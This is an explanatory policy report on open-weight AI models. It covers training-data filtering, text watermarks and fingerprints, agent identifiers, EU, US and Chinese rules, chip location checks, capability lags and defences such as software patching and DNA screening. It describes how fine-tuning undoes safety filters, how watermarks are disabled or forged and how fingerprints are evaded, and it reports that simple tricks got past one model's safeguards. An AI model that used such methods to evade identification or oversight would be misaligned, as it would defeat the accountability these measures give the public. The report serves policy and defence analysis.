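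These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted the wording of papers. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of a subject long before it can answer hard questions about it. The experiments also used models of different sizes and removed different subjects. The number of tokens needed to undo a defence can therefore be compared fairly only within one experiment.

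There is also a theoretical limit to what removing harmful documents from the training data can guarantee. If a developer removes all of them, the finished model's parameters contain no information about those particular documents. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that the permitted data can still support the harmful task. For instance, a model that has learned plenty of ordinary chemistry may need very little extra training to learn a dangerous part of it.

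O'Brien and colleagues think filtering is suited to removing precise facts found in a small share of documents, but doubt that it can remove general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Results also depend on how well the developer does the filtering. Casper and colleagues cite tests that found the filtering used for OpenAI's gpt-oss ineffective.

Hacking is a particularly difficult case because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. In October 2026, Moonshot AI said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). The company said it did not want an open release to advance the frontier of hacking ability. As a result, the model may give worse answers to users who ask for an attack, but also to a small company checking its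 own software for flaws. Outside testers would need to determine how long the filter would hold against someone with a good collection of hacking examples.

### How a text watermark works

A safeguard tries to prevent harm, whereas an identity mark helps people trace it afterwards, as Remote ID does for drones. The best-known mark for AI-written text is a statistical watermark. A common version works like this:

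1. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the preceding text divide its vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. The program that runs the model makes green tokens slightly more likely.
3. Someone with the key later repeats the division for each token and counts how many are green.

A reader sees nothing unusual, because there is often more than one good choice for the next word. In a passage of 200 tokens by a human writer, about 100 should be green by chance. Suppose a watermarked passage has 140. The standard test is:

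z = (green tokens − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here n is the length of the passage, and z measures how far the number of green tokens is from what chance would produce. With 140 green tokens out of 200, z is 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million passages.

If a student rewrites half the passage, the number of green tokens should fall to about 120. Chance would produce at least that many in about one in 350 passages, so a university that treated 120 or more as proof would wrongly accuse nearly 30 students for every 10,000 honest essays it checked. Short texts are even harder to judge. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same 70 percent as in the first example, but chance would produce at least that many about 6 percent of the time.

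This watermark depends on the program that chooses the tokens. A company that hosts a model controls that program, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home can use a different one. Casper and colleagues note that users can disable such marks. Doing so is much like switching off a drone's identification signal, except that nobody nearby could notice.

### Putting the watermark into the weights

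Developers can instead train the model so that its own parameters favour the green tokens, whatever program runs it. The watermark then has to survive changes people make for ordinary reasons. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) identifies four such changes: compressing the parameters to fit a smaller computer, removing some of them, merging the model with another, and fine-tuning it.

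*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a watermark that survived every merging method tested, without making the original model worse. Fine-tuning remains a problem. *OpenStamp* (2026) compares several watermarks on a 7-billion-parameter model during further training on about 60 million tokens of web text. All of them weakened, though OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect. Teaching a model to follow instructions can also leave the watermark strong in general text but weaker in the model's answers to requests, the text most people would want to check.

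A watermark in the weights should therefore catch many careless users, such as someone who posts a model's answers under a false name without editing them. It is unlikely to catch someone determined to avoid detection, who can fine-tune the model, reword the text with another model, or choose a model without a watermark.

If only the developer holds a watermark's detection key, everyone else has to trust the developer's verdict. Publishing the key lets people edit a text until the detector misses it, or forge the watermark to make human writing look machine-generated. Police face a similar problem with drone Remote ID messages that carry no proof of who sent them.

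A watermark shared by every copy of a model reveals little about the person using it. A hosted service could give each customer a different watermark key, which would make a harmful message easier to trace but could also expose a whistleblower. Separate keys wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because everyone downloads the same file.

### What fingerprints and provenance labels add

A model fingerprint identifies the model itself rather than its text. The tester asks a suspect model carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with the original's. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) uses the term only for methods that leave the original unchanged, but other researchers also use it for marks that a developer plants during training. In *ForgetMark* (2026), for example, the developer trains the model to "forget" the answers to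 a secret set of questions. In the paper's own tests, the method identified every marked model, and the models performed as well as before.

These tests mostly serve developers who suspect that a company is selling their model as its own. The suspect has several ways to resist:

- Altering the model can change its answers. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* notes that one earlier method misses models that someone has fine-tuned or compressed.
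- Whoever runs the model can look out for the test questions. *SIF* (2026) shows that earlier fingerprints for models that handle images and text used odd questions or answers, which were easy to detect and remove.
- A rival can claim a model falsely. *iSeal* (2025) warns that if a fingerprint relies only on a finished model's natural answers, anyone with access can extract similar features and say the model is theirs. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes newer fingerprints intended to prevent this.

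A tester who has a suspect model's weights can compare them directly with those of a known model. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. A site that distributes models could use these methods to recognise altered copies of a model it has removed. They are little help with a model kept on a private computer.

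Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the model and not its user, much as a sensor can recognise a DJI drone by its radio signal but can't identify the owner. If three million people have downloaded a model, knowing that it generated a fraudulent email hardly narrows the search for the sender. But fingerprints barely affect ordinary users' privacy or how useful the model is to them.

A provenance label is a record attached to a file that lists its origin and edits, usually with a digital signature that reveals tampering. A news agency can use one to show that a photograph came from its own camera. But taking a screenshot or copying text into a new document removes the label, so a missing label doesn't prove anything about a file's origin. Labels help honest publishers more than they hinder people who want to hide where a file came from. They can also expose a photographer's name or location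 unless the software lets the user leave those out.

Models can have provenance records too. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let a developer prove how it trained a model without publishing all the details. A hospital choosing between altered versions of an open model could use such a proof to check that a supplier had used the training process it advertised. But someone who altered a model to commit fraud would not provide one.

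### Identifiers for AI agents

AI agents need a different kind of identification because they take actions as well as produce text. An agent might book a hotel, move money or email a stranger, and the person it deals with may not know who is responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that agents carry an identifier linked to an "agent card" with further information. A unique identifier could connect an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer (whoever runs the agent as a service).

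In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further by proposing a separate identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as each Boeing 747 has its own serial number. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up information about it. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most worthwhile where a system could have a large effect, such as in financial transactions or contact with real people.

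For example, a travel agency's AI agent might reserve 50 hotel rooms by mistake. If the agent had an identifier, the hotel could contact its operator, check whether it had made other bookings and block only that agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists incident response among the main benefits of identifiers.

*AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype of a registry that gives each AI contributor to scientific research a permanent identifier and a public profile. A record should include the agent's name and type, the model it uses, its linked human operator and its published work. Journals could ask for the identifier when they receive a paper. The system covers only research, and its description shows that a registry is technically simple to build, but not whether many people will register.

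Like drone registration, agent identifiers work best for people who are willing to use them. The proposal in *Visibility into AI Agents* relies on deployers to attach the identifier, but someone who runs an agent on an open-weight model is both its user and its deployer. A careless user may keep an identifier that the software adds automatically, but someone trying to evade the rules can leave it out or change it.

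The other party can respond by refusing agents without an identifier. This is practical for a bank, which already checks who its customers are, but much harder for an ordinary website, because an agent can use a web browser as a person would. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also notes that ordinary programs have no such identifiers, and that extending the system to all software may be infeasible. A website that blocked every program without an identifier would therefore block many harmless tools.

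Criminals could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. If a shopping agent shows the same identifier everywhere, shops could also combine their records of its owner's purchases. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's system, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Local identifiers would make it harder for shops to track a customer across sites, but also for investigators to connect a series of frauds at different shops.

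## Where can rules on widely copied AI models still be enforced?

Governments can still enforce rules on companies that train, distribute or host open-weight models, and on the banks, software makers and DNA suppliers that someone misusing a model has to get past. They can do very little about a private copy on someone's own computer. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones on general tests and six to seven months behind on hacking, which gives defenders some warning. But five months into one large attempt to use such a head start, software developers had fixed fewer than 2 percent of the flaws that AI had found.

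| Point of control | What officials can check | How people escape | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training records and test results before release | Publishing from abroad, or altering a model after release | Testing, and a wait for users |
| Download site | Known files and close copies | Other sites and direct file sharing | Moderators' time |
| Cloud company | Who rents the hardware, and how much | Small rentals, front companies or their own machines | Identity checks on ordinary customers |
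| Chip maker | Who bought a chip, and perhaps where it is | Smuggling and older chips | Lost sales and new equipment |
| Business using a model | Its records and how it treats customers | Criminals don't register as businesses | Paperwork, which weighs most on small firms |
| Target of misuse | Whether it has basic defences | Attacking a weaker target | Repairs, screening and delayed transactions |

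### What European law requires of developers

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it holds the only copy, and a rule can still stop the release. The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even from abroad, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

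Open models are partly exempt from the European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the developer must use a free and open licence, make no money from the model and publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Their developers must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe, even if the weights are open.

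The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb gives the number:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses about 103 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens of text. Developers often train large models on at least that much, so the largest open models probably don't qualify for the exemption.

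People who alter a model mostly escape these duties. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who modifies a model may count as its developer if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation. *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens to attack a filter on a model trained on 550 billion, and reaching a third would have taken about 600 times as many. Someone who removes a safeguard and publishes the result therefore falls far below the threshold, although other laws may still apply.

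The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million ceiling applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million.

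Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the European Commission's powers among the broadest any government has claimed over advanced AI. The Commission plans to use them sparingly. Its AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which staff and the developer discuss problems, and to use formal powers if the talks fail. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

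A recall of an open-weight model could remove the developer's download page, but not the copies people already have. The Commission would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no money or customers in Europe. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) criticises the Act and its code of practice for gaps in addressing hacking risks from open models.

### American and Chinese rules on release

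No American law requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. The White House has a voluntary review of new models, but it reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Federal testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine foreign open models after release. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it appeared, though well behind the strongest closed American models. The testers didn't need Z.ai's help, because anyone can download the model. Defenders can learn from the findings what to expect, but the findings come too late to affect the release.

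States have gone a little further. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and it places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It does not ban open release. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

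China regulates AI services more than model files. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material. These rules don't apply to someone in another country who downloads a Chinese model and runs it privately.

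Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to release model weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped accepting subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. By releasing the weights, it could let other companies supply the hardware.

Moonshot's releases leave a short gap between offering a model as a hosted service and publishing its weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot offered the hosted model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. That gave outsiders up to 12 days to test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. A law could require a longer gap, but every legitimate user would then have to wait longer for the weights.

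### Sites that distribute models

Most people get open models from a few well-known sites, the largest being Hugging Face. Governments can order such a site to remove a file, and the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to handle reports of illegal content. But a model isn't illegal just because it could help a criminal, so officials would first need a law defining which models a site must refuse.

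A site can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file. Changing a single parameter defeats that check, so the site would have to compare the file's weights with those of known models. If moderators checked each of Hugging Face's two million public models by hand for 15 minutes, the job would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 people working for a year. Checking only the 1,000 most popular models would take 250 hours and cover the files that careless users are most likely to find.

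Determined users can find copies of a model elsewhere if a site removes it. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone leaked the weights through a file-sharing network. Meta asked sites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them.

Payment companies can sometimes put pressure on a site when the law doesn't. In May 2025, Civitai, which hosts image models, banned models that imitate real people after demands from its card processors. This pressure only works on sites that need to take payments, so it can't be used against a free file-sharing network.

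### Cloud companies and chip makers

Many people use open models through a commercial host because they lack the hardware to run them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported in August 2026 that one such host handled more than 40 trillion tokens a day. These hosts can screen requests, but a company that only rents out machines would usually have to inspect private data to see what its customers run. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers.

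Spending limits would catch few hackers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could attack a simulated company network. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. A rule that flagged customers who spent $10,000 would miss both runs.

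Controls on chips have more effect on developers who train large models. The US government restricts exports of the best chips, but smugglers can buy them in one country and ship them to another. Several proposals would therefore have chips prove where they are:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and records where the buyer says the chip will be.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
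3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer, and about 26 through optical fibre, where signals are slower.

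A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can't look closer than it is unless someone extracts its key and puts it in a device in Malaysia. It can still look farther away, and a slow network can have the same effect, making an honest owner look suspicious. A chip disconnected from the internet can't reply, and regulators would have to decide whether to treat a missing reply as a violation.

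A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require location checks on exported AI chips. Nvidia, the main manufacturer, denied putting tracking devices or hidden off-switches in its chips after Chinese officials questioned it about them that July. In December it said it had built optional software for checking a chip's location. Manufacturers may lose sales if foreign buyers fear that Washington can watch or disable the chips they buy.

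Even a perfect location check would not reveal what a chip was doing, and it couldn't cover every machine able to run a harmful model. Models that fit on consumer hardware perform as well as the best models did a year or less earlier, according to a 2025 finding listed in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Chip controls might slow the training of the next leading model, but they can do little to stop someone from running an older one on a gaming computer.

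### Businesses that run a model

A bank or online shop that uses an open model has an address, a bank account and usually a regulator. Officials can inspect its records and punish it for harm to customers, no matter who trained the model. Soares notes that new EU rules, which began to apply in August 2026, should make it easier for people to tell when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic material.

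These businesses may need to add their own safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that testers from the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web. A company that builds a public chatbot on such a model should add a filter, and a regulator can test whether it has. No regulator oversees fraudsters who run the model at home, and they have no reason to add a filter.

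### How much warning does the capability lag give?

The capability lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and in open-weight ones. It has to be measured separately for each kind of capability.

| What the test covers | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |
| General ability, best American model | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 3 December 2026 |
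| Hacking (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |

The general figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first scored as well. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so they may have had more warning than the public.

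*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model for hacking, but that result predates the release of Kimi's weights. Because Moonshot filtered Kimi's training data, the three-month general lag is a poor guide to how well Kimi can attack a network.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the kind of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulation had no active defenders. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

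Developers can also prepare their models for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Suppose testers find a dangerous new hacking ability in a closed model on 1 January. At the current pace, an open model might match it in July. A regulator that spent two months confirming the result would have four or five months left to warn software makers, get the worst flaws repaired and make sure hospitals and power companies installed the updates. If officials planned around the three-month general lag, they might rush out weak repairs, but it would be worse to assume that every dangerous ability takes six months to spread.

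### Does distillation shorten the lag?

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong hosted model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Keeping the strong model's weights secret doesn't prevent this.

It can also be cheap. Willison gives a price of $10 per million tokens of output for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. At that rate, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000, plus a smaller charge for the questions. If OpenAI limited each account to 1,000 answers a day, someone with 100 accounts could collect the million answers in ten days. Hosts can look for linked accounts and hide a model's reasoning, but stricter checks inconvenience researchers and businesses that send many requests.

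OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and American companies and officials have since accused other Chinese developers of doing the same. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competitors. Distillation itself is legal and common, and developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

The two sides disagree about how much of the progress in open models distillation explains. If Chinese developers depend on American models' answers, American companies could lengthen the lag by guarding their services better. If they mostly depend on their own researchers and chips, better guarding would change little. Epoch AI's April 2026 newsletter considered both distillation and talent as ways for Chinese and open-model companies to keep up. Open models follow closed ones by a few months, but this doesn't show how much they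 rely on distillation, since a rival working independently could also arrive a few months later.

Dangerous skills are harder to distill directly, because a hosted model may refuse to answer questions about them. But a developer who copies a model's general programming ability may also copy some of its hacking ability.

### Could software makers repair flaws in time?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write programs to exploit them. It gave defenders a head start by letting only about 50 partners and other trusted users access the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older model had helped it find two versions earlier.

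Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and published the results so far on 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by the model, all levels | 23,019 |
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Genuine | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
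| Of those, repaired | 75 |

The numbers in the later rows are small partly because the project was only weeks old. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

The number of repairs was still low in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, or 1.6 percent, and he could not reconcile the two. Maintainers had received about 2,300 reports, not counting those withdrawn. Even by the dashboard's higher count, they were repairing about 84 flaws a month and would need almost two years to deal with the rest. Some maintainers may have made repairs without announcing them. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, but his count comes from Anthropic's own records.

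Many of the findings matter less than the totals suggest. Among flaws rated by both the model and maintainers, the model rated 91.5 percent as serious and maintainers 51.3 percent. Companies that repair their own code also fix flaws faster. Anthropic's customers used another of its tools to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

By then an open model had caught up. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

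Publishing a security fix can help attackers until users install the update. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update reaches users. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to visit a malicious web page. Software makers can reduce this risk by shipping updates sooner after they publish a fix. Governments can require prompt updates from companies more easily than from volunteers.

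### Screening DNA orders and bank payments

Some defences work whichever AI model the attacker used. Someone who wants to build a virus from an AI's instructions will probably need to buy DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

This screening has been uneven in tests. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the fragments. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97 percent of the designs judged most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers and did not make the proteins.

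A 3 percent miss rate is too high if a buyer can keep trying. If a buyer orders 50 different designs and each has an independent 3 percent chance of passing, at least one would get through 78 percent of the time. In practice the supplier should notice the 48 or so that failed and report the customer, so checking customers' identities matters as much as checking sequences. The buyer could also look for a supplier that does not screen. A 2024 American framework covered only purchases made with federal research money, and President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025.

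Banks have more experience, because criminals test their defences every day. According to the trade body UK Finance, British banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised payments in 2024, about 67 percent of the total by value, and lost £722 million. Since October 2024, they have also had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and the recipient's banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments. Honest customers sometimes have to wait while a bank checks their payments.

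These figures cover all kinds of fraud and do not measure how well banks stop fraud that uses AI. Anthropic reports one case in which a bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues for much wider use of AI that learns normal behaviour and flags exceptions, but it offers no measured results.

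### Restrict release, keep weights open, or prepare for their spread?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made an influential case for preparing for misuse in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that a single attack could be catastrophic, but objects that matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper each year, even as training the best model gets more expensive.

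For example, suppose a model that can help a novice attack a power grid costs $100 million to train, and that this cost falls by two-thirds each year (both numbers are invented). After three years it costs $3.7 million, and after six about $137,000. A government that began by watching a few large companies would eventually have to watch thousands of small ones. Toner thinks this would become ineffective and oppressive. She would instead treat the delay before the ability becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which to strengthen defences against it.

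*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argued that limits on development become less practical as the number of developers grows, and that they also block useful applications. Some security agencies now seem to share this view. In June 2026, agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged organisations to prepare for faster AI attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets this as an admission that the agencies can no longer keep such abilities from hostile actors.

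People who would restrict the most dangerous releases reply that defenders may need longer than the buffer lasts. A simple formula shows what is at stake:

months of exposure = time needed to repair − capability lag − any extra delay

If repairs take 12 months and the lag is 6.5 months, attackers have 5.5 months to use the ability. Delaying the open release by three months cuts that to 2.5 months. If repairs take two years, the same delay only cuts it from 17.5 months to 14.5. Supporters of restriction can also point out that a developer who waits can easily publish later, whereas publication is permanent, as AISI stresses.

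Toner accepts part of this reply. She favours limited delays but disagrees with plans to block access indefinitely. She admits that adaptation could fail if AI advances very quickly or the repairs prove too hard. She also excludes from her argument the risk of people losing control of AI, because she is much less confident that society could adapt to it.

Defenders of open weights question whether the danger justifies even a delay. According to AISI, open models let users keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and rely on it not to change, and they let researchers study the model directly. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies. Krywko reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called a world dominated by open models "a dystopian hellscape", but OpenAI would lose business in such a world.

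Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open from the start. GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence of greater harm. Then a run of critical software flaws became public in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to lure people to a malicious site. A month with little reported harm is weak evidence in either direction, because companies often discover break-ins long after they happen.

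Strict control would also take great effort. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, limiting nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The essay adds that inspectors at least had a scarce material, enriched uranium, to look for. The International Center for Law & Economics expects control of AI to end up more like fraud prevention.

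In their review of open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues take a position between banning releases and leaving them alone. They list 16 unsolved technical problems, from filtering training data to tracking altered models after release, and want developers to publish their safety methods and tests along with their weights. A regulator could build on this by requiring developers to attack their own models before release, including by fine-tuning away the refusals. If the altered model was no more dangerous than models already available, blocking it would protect nobody. If it could help a novice make a biological weapon, officials would have to decide before release, because a new vaccine takes months at best, while software makers can send out a patch within days.
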